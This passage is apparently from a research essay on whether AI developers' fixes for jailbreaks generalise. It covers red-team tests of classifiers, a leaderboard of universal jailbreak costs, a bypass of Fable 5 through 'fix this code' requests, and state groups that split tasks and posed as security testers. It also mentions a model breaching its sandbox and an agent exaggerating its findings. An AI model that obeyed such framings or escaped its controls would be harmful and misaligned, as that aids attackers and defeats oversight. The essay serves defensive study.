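The incident is also evidence that lessons from earlier models didn't cover the new one. Several generations of less persistent models had not exposed the flaw in the sandbox, which in the flaw-discovery model means they found it at a rate close to zero. The AI system was both the system OpenAI wanted to make safe and the attacker on the sandbox, so making it more capable immediately made the attacker stronger.

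In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause and the candid report but doubted the fix. He argued that iterative deployment can work if the developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who only patches symptoms is "sitting on a time bomb". He thought the new monitor mostly caught the model's attempts to get around restrictions and did little to reduce its tendency to make them, so a smarter model might make attempts the monitor would miss. OpenAI also changed the model's training, but its replay test measured how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught, not how often the model attempted them.

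Only tests on a more capable model could show whether the repairs last. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed a day later, did not test them, because OpenAI had deliberately left the new safeguards off during the evaluation in which the breach happened. The breach does show that a company can learn a lesson in one part of its work and leave another part exposed. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning.

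OpenAI's stated view of progress has also become harder to reconcile with premise 4. In early 2025, the company described a continuous world in which each system prepares it for the next. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that rigorous safety arguments are harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

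## Measurements of safeguards on released models

Anyone who tries to misuse a commercial chatbot faces all of the company's defences at once. Outside testers can attack the same combined defences and measure how much work it takes to break them. They rarely know which past attacks the company learned from, so they can more easily show that a model has become harder to break than explain why.

### Seven hours instead of ten minutes

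Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute has one of the longest records of testing AI safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 AI systems. The team found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, and the jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

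The 40-fold rise in effort that Davies described comes from two of these tests, both on biological misuse. The experts needed about 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, for which they had to invent a new universal jailbreak.

How much protection this adds depends on the attacker. Someone who can only copy jailbreaks from the internet might fail to jailbreak the second model, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a working jailbreak. But an OC2 attacker, a capable professional with several weeks to spend, would be delayed by only about a day.

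The figure is also an imperfect measure of learning. The institute doesn't name the two models, and if different companies made them, part of the rise reflects a difference between companies. But the team was improving its attacks over this period, so the rise for an attacker of constant skill may have been more than 40-fold.

### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for the rest

Davies reported that a single model's safeguards held for about five hours against biological misuse and about 10 minutes against other harmful requests. This gap is better evidence about transfer between kinds of request, because the model and the testers were the same and only the subject changed. If the defences had mainly learned to recognise disguises, they should have worked about equally well on any subject. They evidently depended much more on recognising biology.

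The UK AI Security Institute gives two reasons for gaps like this. Companies design some of their extra monitoring for one category of harm, so it doesn't protect against the others. Some categories also have fewer harmless uses, so a company can block requests strictly without turning away many honest users. The institute also found that, even within a category, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

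Premise 4 needs protection to spread from low-stakes requests to high-stakes ones, and this test shows only that it failed to spread the other way. But most public misuse concerns ordinary harmful requests, so if practice against the public were the main source of robustness, those requests should be at least as well defended as biology, and they were not. A company may have seen the public's attacks and decided that stricter filters for mild harms would annoy too many users. Even then, the additional hours of protection for biology must have come mainly from work aimed at biology.

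### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented example of such work. The researchers start with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of what a model may and may not discuss. For instance, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then vary this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and disguising it with known jailbreak techniques. They also ask a model to write new attacks based on descriptions of known techniques.

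Two classifiers learn from the results. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut the answer off partway through.

This method could plausibly turn low-stakes attacks into protection against high-stakes ones. Developers have few real examples of people seeking help with weapons, but they can create training examples without them by applying known jailbreaks to topics from the constitution. For example, a jailbreak that a hobbyist used to get a rude story can be reused in a training example about nerve agents. In an automated test on chemical weapons, a model with these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. But the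 test attacks were fixed in advance and could not adapt to the classifiers.

### Invited experts and an open crowd

Sharma and colleagues also had people attack an early version. They invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional classifiers*, 183 of them actively took part. The researchers' central estimate is that they spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours per active participant.

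Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, nobody got more than six. One participant's apparent success came from a bug in the surrounding software, which better classifier training would not have fixed. The bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had detected harmful content.

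Anthropic then opened a challenge to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part between February 3 and 10, 2025, and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. They had to pass eight levels, each with a forbidden question. Four teams passed all eight and earned a total of $55,000. One used a single universal jailbreak, another came close to doing so, and the other two used several different jailbreaks.

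Within a week, an open crowd did what the invited group had not done in thousands of hours. This supports Anderson's argument that large public trials bring in a useful variety of testers. The comparison isn't fair, though. The prototype in the first test refused far more harmless requests than Anthropic's later versions, so the public probably faced a more permissive system, and it had fewer questions to get through. The two groups may also have been similar in skill. An open contest with a $20,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak attracts professionals, and the total paid out lies between RAND's budget limits for OC2 and OC3.

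### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed two families of attack that the first design handled badly. In one, the attacker scatters a request through harmless-looking text. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that the output classifier, which doesn't receive the question, can't interpret the answer. Both can make the model less competent. One such attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32.3%.

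*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads each answer together with the question. The researchers later added a classifier that uses less compute in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. Red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a serious flaw whenever an attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

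| System | Red-teaming queries | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The new design roughly halved the rate of serious flaws, about the same improvement as in the earlier experiments where attackers could practise on the defence. With so few flaws, luck could explain much of the difference. If the first two systems had been equally weak, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that the exchange classifier had two or fewer of their 15 flaws. The time needed to find a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered rose more, from 27 hours on average to 100, but only one person found such a jailbreak for the exchange classifier.

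The final version also uses probes on the guarded model. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. This version flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic didn't gain this robustness by turning away more honest users.

A universal jailbreak may exist even though none was found. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage version didn't find one either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer relying only on the bounty would have overestimated how well that version resisted the strongest attackers.

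### The price of a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's tests cover only its own models. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, claims of authority and text encodings, mostly by adapting public material. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

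They tested the combinations on requests about five kinds of threats: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests about any one kind.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
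|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI puts the cost of bypassing Grok 4.5's safeguards in cybersecurity alone at $24. The leaderboard's prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

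Expertise made universal jailbreaks much easier to find. About 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of expert ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. But both searches had most success against the same pairings of model and area, with a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten pairings of these two models with the five areas.

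This is encouraging for premise 4. If novices succeed in the same places as experts, a developer who fixes the weaknesses novices find will also hinder experts. But the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks, and so was unlikely to discover a new kind of weakness. The correlation also comes only from the two weaker models. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for the two stronger models, so we can't tell whether experts would find different weaknesses from novices once a developer has fixed the easy ones.

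The zeros also don't rule out universal jailbreaks within FAR.AI's own collection. Finding none in 1,000 random trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 300,000 working combinations out of 100 million. The researchers did not test attacks that adapt to the target. Franco's tree search, which does adapt, got harmful answers from Fable 5 on about 5% of attempts, though it used a different set of requests and did not produce a universal jailbreak.

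Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts that were widely circulated. If they were right, premise 3 holds for particular wordings. However, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained vulnerable to the techniques behind those wordings. A repair can also be limited to one subject area. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

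The ranking of models could change with a different type of attack. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* compares single-message and multi-message attacks on 15 models. When the attacker could send several messages, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points on eight models, and some models were more vulnerable to single messages. Cisco sells AI security products, but its results agree with the earlier experiments in which multi-message attacks got past defences that had resisted single messages.

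### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, FAR.AI's Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found a much larger gap in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under a simple attack that reuses the same short piece of text every time. The attack worked in every area they tested and takes no skill to repeat.

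Comparing this result directly with the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be misleading, because people who download a model can run it without classifiers, so Moonshot can't rely on the kind of protection Anthropic built. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) accounts for this difference in its safety index by testing closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models without safety classifiers. Davies's team found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Kimi's result therefore shows how little refusal training alone may protect a model, but not whether Moonshot trained its model worse than Anthropic did.

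Moonshot also used a defence that doesn't depend on predicting jailbreaks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Government evaluators had tested the previous model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards allowed help with developing software exploits, according to results published by NIST, the American standards agency. If the reduction lasts, a jailbroken K3.1 Pro might agree to help with a cyberattack but do it badly, which compliance rates alone can't show.

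### The latest figures

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for models released as recently as November 2026. It gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds, both for single messages and for conversations. The last two columns show how many attempts an attacker would need for a 50% chance of at least one success, if attempts were independent.

| Model | Success per attempt, chemical | Success per attempt, biological | Attempts for an even chance, chemical | Attempts for an even chance, biological |
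|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | About 49 | About 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | About 30 | About 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | About 12 | About 11 |

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who repeats a failed idea will probably fail again, while one who learns from failures will do better than the table's figures. A company may also suspend the account before the attacker has made 49 attempts. A single success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so low but measurable rates like these are compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's earlier model.

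Gray Swan's public contest in the second half of November covered 24 models. Attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A rate of 0.3% is very good, but contestants in Nasr and colleagues' study eventually beat every challenge, including some on which only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions worked.

### Public attacks or paid work

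The best-protected models have clearly improved, but how much attacks by the public contributed is less clear. All four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard were available to the public, yet the cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold. Public exposure alone therefore doesn't produce strong safeguards. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards result from more than a year of repeated work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute likewise attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort and resources companies put into them.

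Some of this work happens before a model is released. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several weeks the company spent attacking and hardening its own system. Professional researchers outside the companies also report weaknesses. Davies's team has found attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and worked with the company to fix the vulnerabilities. According to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the organization told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that many leading models would try to persuade simulated users on harmful topics such as radicalization. Newer versions from all three companies did so much less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases.

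Still, the public contributes more than these examples suggest. Anthropic trains its classifiers on known jailbreak techniques, some of which probably began with hobbyists. In May 2025, the company started an invitation-only bounty and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on public forums, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Some public attackers are also paid, since Gray Swan has awarded more than $1 million in prizes to people who entered its open contests.

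No published study separates the two influences, but a company could separate them using its own records. It would need to know who found each jailbreak (an ordinary user, a paid tester or an employee) and how long that took. It could then train one classifier on jailbreaks from ordinary users and another on the same number from paid testers, and set both to block the same share of harmless requests. New experts who had seen none of these jailbreaks would attack both classifiers without knowing which was which. If the classifier trained on ordinary users' jailbreaks took almost as long to break as the other, that would be strong evidence for premise 4.

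At the rates Cunningham and colleagues measured, the experiment would require roughly 2.7 million queries to each version for an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference. Comparing many smaller tests from different companies might be cheaper, but the companies would have to grade jailbreaks in the same way. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale in November. Like the scale security engineers use for software flaws, it would rate severity. The rating would depend on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. To answer the question about transfer, companies would also have to record who found each jailbreak.

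## Case reports: Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and state-backed misuse

Tests on released models measure how much work it takes to break a safeguard. Incident reports also show how companies and governments react when someone breaks one, and what spies and criminals have tried. These reports are less systematic than tests because they cover only incidents that someone noticed and chose to publish.

### Fable 5 and its safety margin

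On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic had to stop ordinary users from exploiting the model's great skill at attacking software.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch.

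Anthropic still expected people to find jailbreaks, so it designed the classifiers to block dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and also many requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these extra blocked requests a *safety margin*. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request in the margin, which is unlikely to help an attacker, while a serious one gets it to answer a dangerous request.

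The margin lets Anthropic learn from successful attacks that are fairly harmless, much as early release is supposed to do over several years. It also burdens honest users, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

### From release to suspension in three days

Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, soon claimed to have bypassed the safeguards by using several AI agents together. The posted examples concerned cybersecurity and chemistry. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) accepted that someone had got past the restriction on cyberattacks. But according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic said the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Settling the question would require comparing the posted answers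 with those of an unprotected model, as Anthropic did when it tested its earlier classifiers.

Researchers at Amazon reported a different method, which the security expert Katie Moussouris described (quoted in Willison, 2026). They asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. Such a script has to try to trigger the flaw, so it can also show an attacker how the flaw works.

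The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on both models on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off every user.

The government has only partly explained its reasons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic by letter to stop exports, for fear that military intelligence users in countries such as Russia or China could use the models. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026). Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Personal relations may also have played a part. Willison quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking who suggested that a change of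 attitude might be enough to resolve the dispute.

### Was the bypass minor?

Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had gained nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere. When it repeated their work, it found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company thought that if the government recalled models over findings like this, no leading developer could release anything new.

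Moussouris and Willison went further and objected to calling it a jailbreak, because programming models are supposed to fix bugs and security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

This argument is strong about the flaws in the report but weaker about the technique. The researchers used known and planted flaws, so their work couldn't show whether the technique would get Fable 5 to find flaws that other models miss. A foreign intelligence service would presumably try it on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but the comparisons it describes all concern the flaws in the Amazon report. A better test would have applied the technique to serious flaws that weaker models can't find, to see whether Fable 5 found them.

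Anthropic looked at what the researchers had obtained, while the government seems to have been more worried about what a stronger attacker might obtain in the same way. This is an example of the problem of premise 4, since a harmless demonstration by a friendly tester is poor evidence of what a hostile expert could do.

### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon reported. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

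The 99% figure covers only the known attack, not other ways of presenting security work as ordinary programming. Anthropic did at least target a kind of behaviour, which is broader than a particular wording. But the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Programmers routinely ask models to fix code, so a company can't block all such requests without losing much of the product's value.

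The suspension stopped anyone from using the jailbreak while Anthropic fixed it, which a normal patch would not have done. But a company can do this only with a model that runs on its own servers, and the suspension also cut off many legitimate users, including people defending computer systems.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, eight days after Fable 5 returned. Its technical report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), describes three groups of attackers who tested the safeguards before the release.

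| Tester | Effort or access | Result | Position at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search | More than 700,000 hours on graphics processors | The best universal jailbreak solved 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks | 0% after repairs |
| Four private organisations | More than a month, with a view of the safeguards' inner workings | Various findings | OpenAI had dealt with all of them |
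| UK AI Security Institute | Several rounds, with similar inside information | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI had worked on fixes for those reported; the institute expected more |

The automated search used the equivalent of one processor running for 80 years. Its best jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The safeguards cut the jailbroken model's score to 10%, and further repairs stopped the jailbreak from working.

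At that point, OpenAI could have reported a perfect score against the best attack it knew, but the UK institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work independently for long periods on finding flaws and developing exploits, and the jailbreaks did not seem to reduce its skill.

Unlike an outsider, the institute's testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the AI system that decides what to block, and they learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker would have to infer this from which requests fail, and might lose an account in the process. "Within hours" is therefore not an estimate of how long a criminal would need. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI, which had less information, found no universal jailbreak for either GPT-5.6 Sol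 or Fable 5 later that month.

The institute had also jailbroken OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, it needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. We can't precisely compare how long the two models took to break, because OpenAI hasn't published a time for each jailbreak of GPT-5.6 and the testers' access may have differed. Still, if the lessons from GPT-5.5 had carried over strongly, expert testers should have found GPT-5.6 much harder to break, and nothing in the published results suggests that they did.

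Stanislav Fort, a founder of the security company AISLE who used to work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (Kahn, 2026) that fixing what the institute found was necessary but "only closes those specific attack instances, not the category as a whole". The institute expected more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks, which supports his view. If each round of testing took the same experts much longer than the last, that would be evidence against his view, because repairs would then be removing more than the reported examples. OpenAI and the institute could check this from their records.

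### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's defence concentrates on universal jailbreaks and doesn't depend on stopping every jailbreak, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. The company argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially and the model gets worse at the task.

This argument depends on OpenAI noticing failed attempts and acting on them, because otherwise the difficulty of an attack doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and each has an 80% chance of getting past the safeguards. If a single blocked step ends the attack, for example because OpenAI bans the account, the chance of finishing is about 1 in 70,000. If the attacker can retry blocked steps, each step takes 1.25 attempts on average, and the whole attack takes only about 63. A universal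 jailbreak, which is what the UK institute found, weakens the argument in both cases because the attacker has to find a way past the safeguards only once.

OpenAI can review, restrict or ban accounts that make repeated attempts. It also tightened its cyber safeguards, which block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. Users can retry blocked requests on less capable models.

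Only some of this work will carry over to the next model. GPT-5.6 Sol has new classifiers that check the model's internal numbers for signs of a harmful answer, but OpenAI has to train and tune them separately for each model because those numbers differ. In tests without the surrounding safeguards, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, so most of the improvement probably came from those safeguards. The testers' skill carries over more easily, because OpenAI returns to the same private organisations for many launches and they build up knowledge and techniques each time.

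The US government treated the two companies very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol became public as the government lifted a restriction on access to it, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), even though the UK institute had found jailbreaks broader than the one in Amazon's report on Fable 5. OpenAI had worked on fixes before the launch, while Anthropic's model was already in public use, which may justify the difference. But it is hard to tell whether the government applied a consistent standard.

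### A jailbreak kept secret

Also in July 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. The claim is hard to assess because outsiders can't test the jailbreak. Secrecy keeps novices from copying it, but unless the developer receives the details, it can't reproduce the jailbreak or tell whether a fix works. The developer is then in much the same position as if an attacker were saving the jailbreak for later, except that it has been warned.

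A private report would avoid most of these problems, but researchers have few good ways to make one. Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, and a co-author write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers, finds that they dispute how serious a jailbreak is, decide alone when to fix it, and don't promise to act. Premise 3 assumes that developers learn about attacks, which is less likely if the people who find them expect to be ignored.

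When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. It also announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### What state-backed groups have done

Amazon's researchers, the UK institute and Pliny were all looking for weaknesses, not trying to harm anyone. The best-known misuse by a well-resourced attacker is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions.

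The operators got past the safeguards by dividing the campaign into tasks that looked harmless on their own. They also told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September because of its sustained activity, spent about ten days tracing its extent, banning accounts and warning victims, and afterwards improved its classifiers. Claude's mistakes had also slowed the attackers, since it sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that didn't work.

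Google has described similar tricks. In November 2025, it reported that a group linked to China had got its Gemini model to help by claiming to be in a hacking competition. An Iranian group had posed as students, but exposed itself by pasting in code that contained the address of one of its own servers. In February 2026, Google reported that another Chinese group had told Gemini to act as a security expert.

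OpenAI reported a failed attempt the same month. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked for help editing reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning but may have done little to protect the prime minister.

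Amateurs also use the methods in these reports: false identities, invented settings and divided requests. This gives some support to premise 4, because if states use the same tricks as amateurs, a defence that really stops amateurs should also stop some state operations.

Less encouragingly, the tricks still worked. Developers had known about role-play and divided requests for years before September 2025, so either the companies hadn't fixed them or the fixes didn't extend to security work by an agent. Anthropic's strongest classifiers at the time targeted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which may explain part of the gap. The attackers also had no reason to try anything harder while simple methods worked. A stronger defence might have stopped them, but it might also have led them to use better methods or another company's model.

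### Attacks missing from the record

These reports include only operations that a company detected and chose to publish. The Chinese group in Anthropic's report sent thousands of requests, often several a second, and the Iranian group revealed its own server. A group that worked slowly, spread its requests over many accounts and never pasted in anything identifying would be much less likely to appear in a report. The published cases are therefore probably biased towards careless or noisy attackers, so they don't show that states rely mainly on simple tricks.

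Safeguards may also prevent misuse without anyone recording it. Someone who gives up after two refusals, or never tries because they expect to fail, leaves little trace. So a growing number of published cases could mean that misuse is increasing, that detection is improving, or just that more people are using the models.

A company could estimate part of what it misses by comparing two monitors that work in different ways. Suppose one detects 20 campaigns, the other detects 15, and 10 campaigns are on both lists. The second monitor found half of the first monitor's 20, which suggests that it finds half of all campaigns. Since it found 15, the total would be about 30. Together the monitors found 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists use this method to count animals, but it assumes that the monitors are independent and that all campaigns are equally easy to detect. The estimate leaves out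 any attacker who knows how to avoid both monitors, and a state agency is more likely to manage that than a petty criminal.

Keeping records for longer lets investigators search them again after learning about a new technique. Partly for this reason, Anthropic began requiring customer data to be kept for 30 days with Fable 5. That is long enough to investigate a sudden burst of activity but much shorter than the year that RAND allows for an OC4 operation.

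### A common scale for severity

The arguments over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic outlined a scale on June 30 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a fuller draft for cybersecurity within days. Anthropic proposes four scores for judging a jailbreak's severity.

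| Score | Low if | High if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | It works on only a single software flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
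| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix is possible.

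According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was close to zero, so it would hardly matter how easy it is to type "fix this code". The universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol would score much higher for breadth. Officials using the scale could still disagree about the scores, but they would have to say which score they disputed.

The scores also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. A company that has learned to ask what an attacker gains over existing tools can ask the same question about any future model, so that learning is more likely to last than most patches for particular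 jailbreaks, which may be useless a year later.

The case for early deployment depends on fixing attacks while they are still minor. However, companies plan to use the scale to decide which jailbreaks need the most urgent response, so they will tend to leave minor ones until later. A technique that gets nothing new out of today's model might get something dangerous out of the next one, so developers should retest old low-scoring jailbreaks whenever they release a more capable model.

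Another difficulty is that the discoverability score would be low for a method that took a state's experts months to develop, even though those experts are the attackers most likely to use it for something catastrophic. The score is sensible for public safety, since thousands of people can copy a published jailbreak. Reviewers could raise the final level for the state's method if they knew it existed.

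The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's November proposal, which Ferreira reported, closely match Anthropic's first three scores. But a shared scale wouldn't determine who does the scoring, and if developers grade jailbreaks of their own products, the disputes over severity that Gleave describes will probably continue.

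## The history of spam filtering

Developers have only a few years of records of jailbreaks, but email providers have fought spam for more than two decades. Most spam is a low-stakes attack, since a single message does little harm, and providers have had billions of examples to learn from. Their history therefore shows what long practice against weak attackers can achieve.

### From keywords to probabilities

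Early filters looked for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". According to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), legitimate mail sometimes contained those words too, and spammers soon switched to spellings like "V1agra". In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described spending about six months on rules of this kind. Looking only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his other mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages.

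Graham then tried letting a program find the evidence itself. He gave it about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 honest ones, and it calculated a spam probability for each word:

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Here b is the number of times the word appears in B spam messages, and g is the number of times it appears in G honest ones. Graham doubled g to make the filter less likely to block honest mail and kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99. A word that appears 40 times in 4,000 spam messages and twice in 4,000 honest ones gets a p of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 0.91.

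For each new message, the filter takes the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for weighing evidence:

P = (product of all p) / (product of all p + product of all (1 − p))

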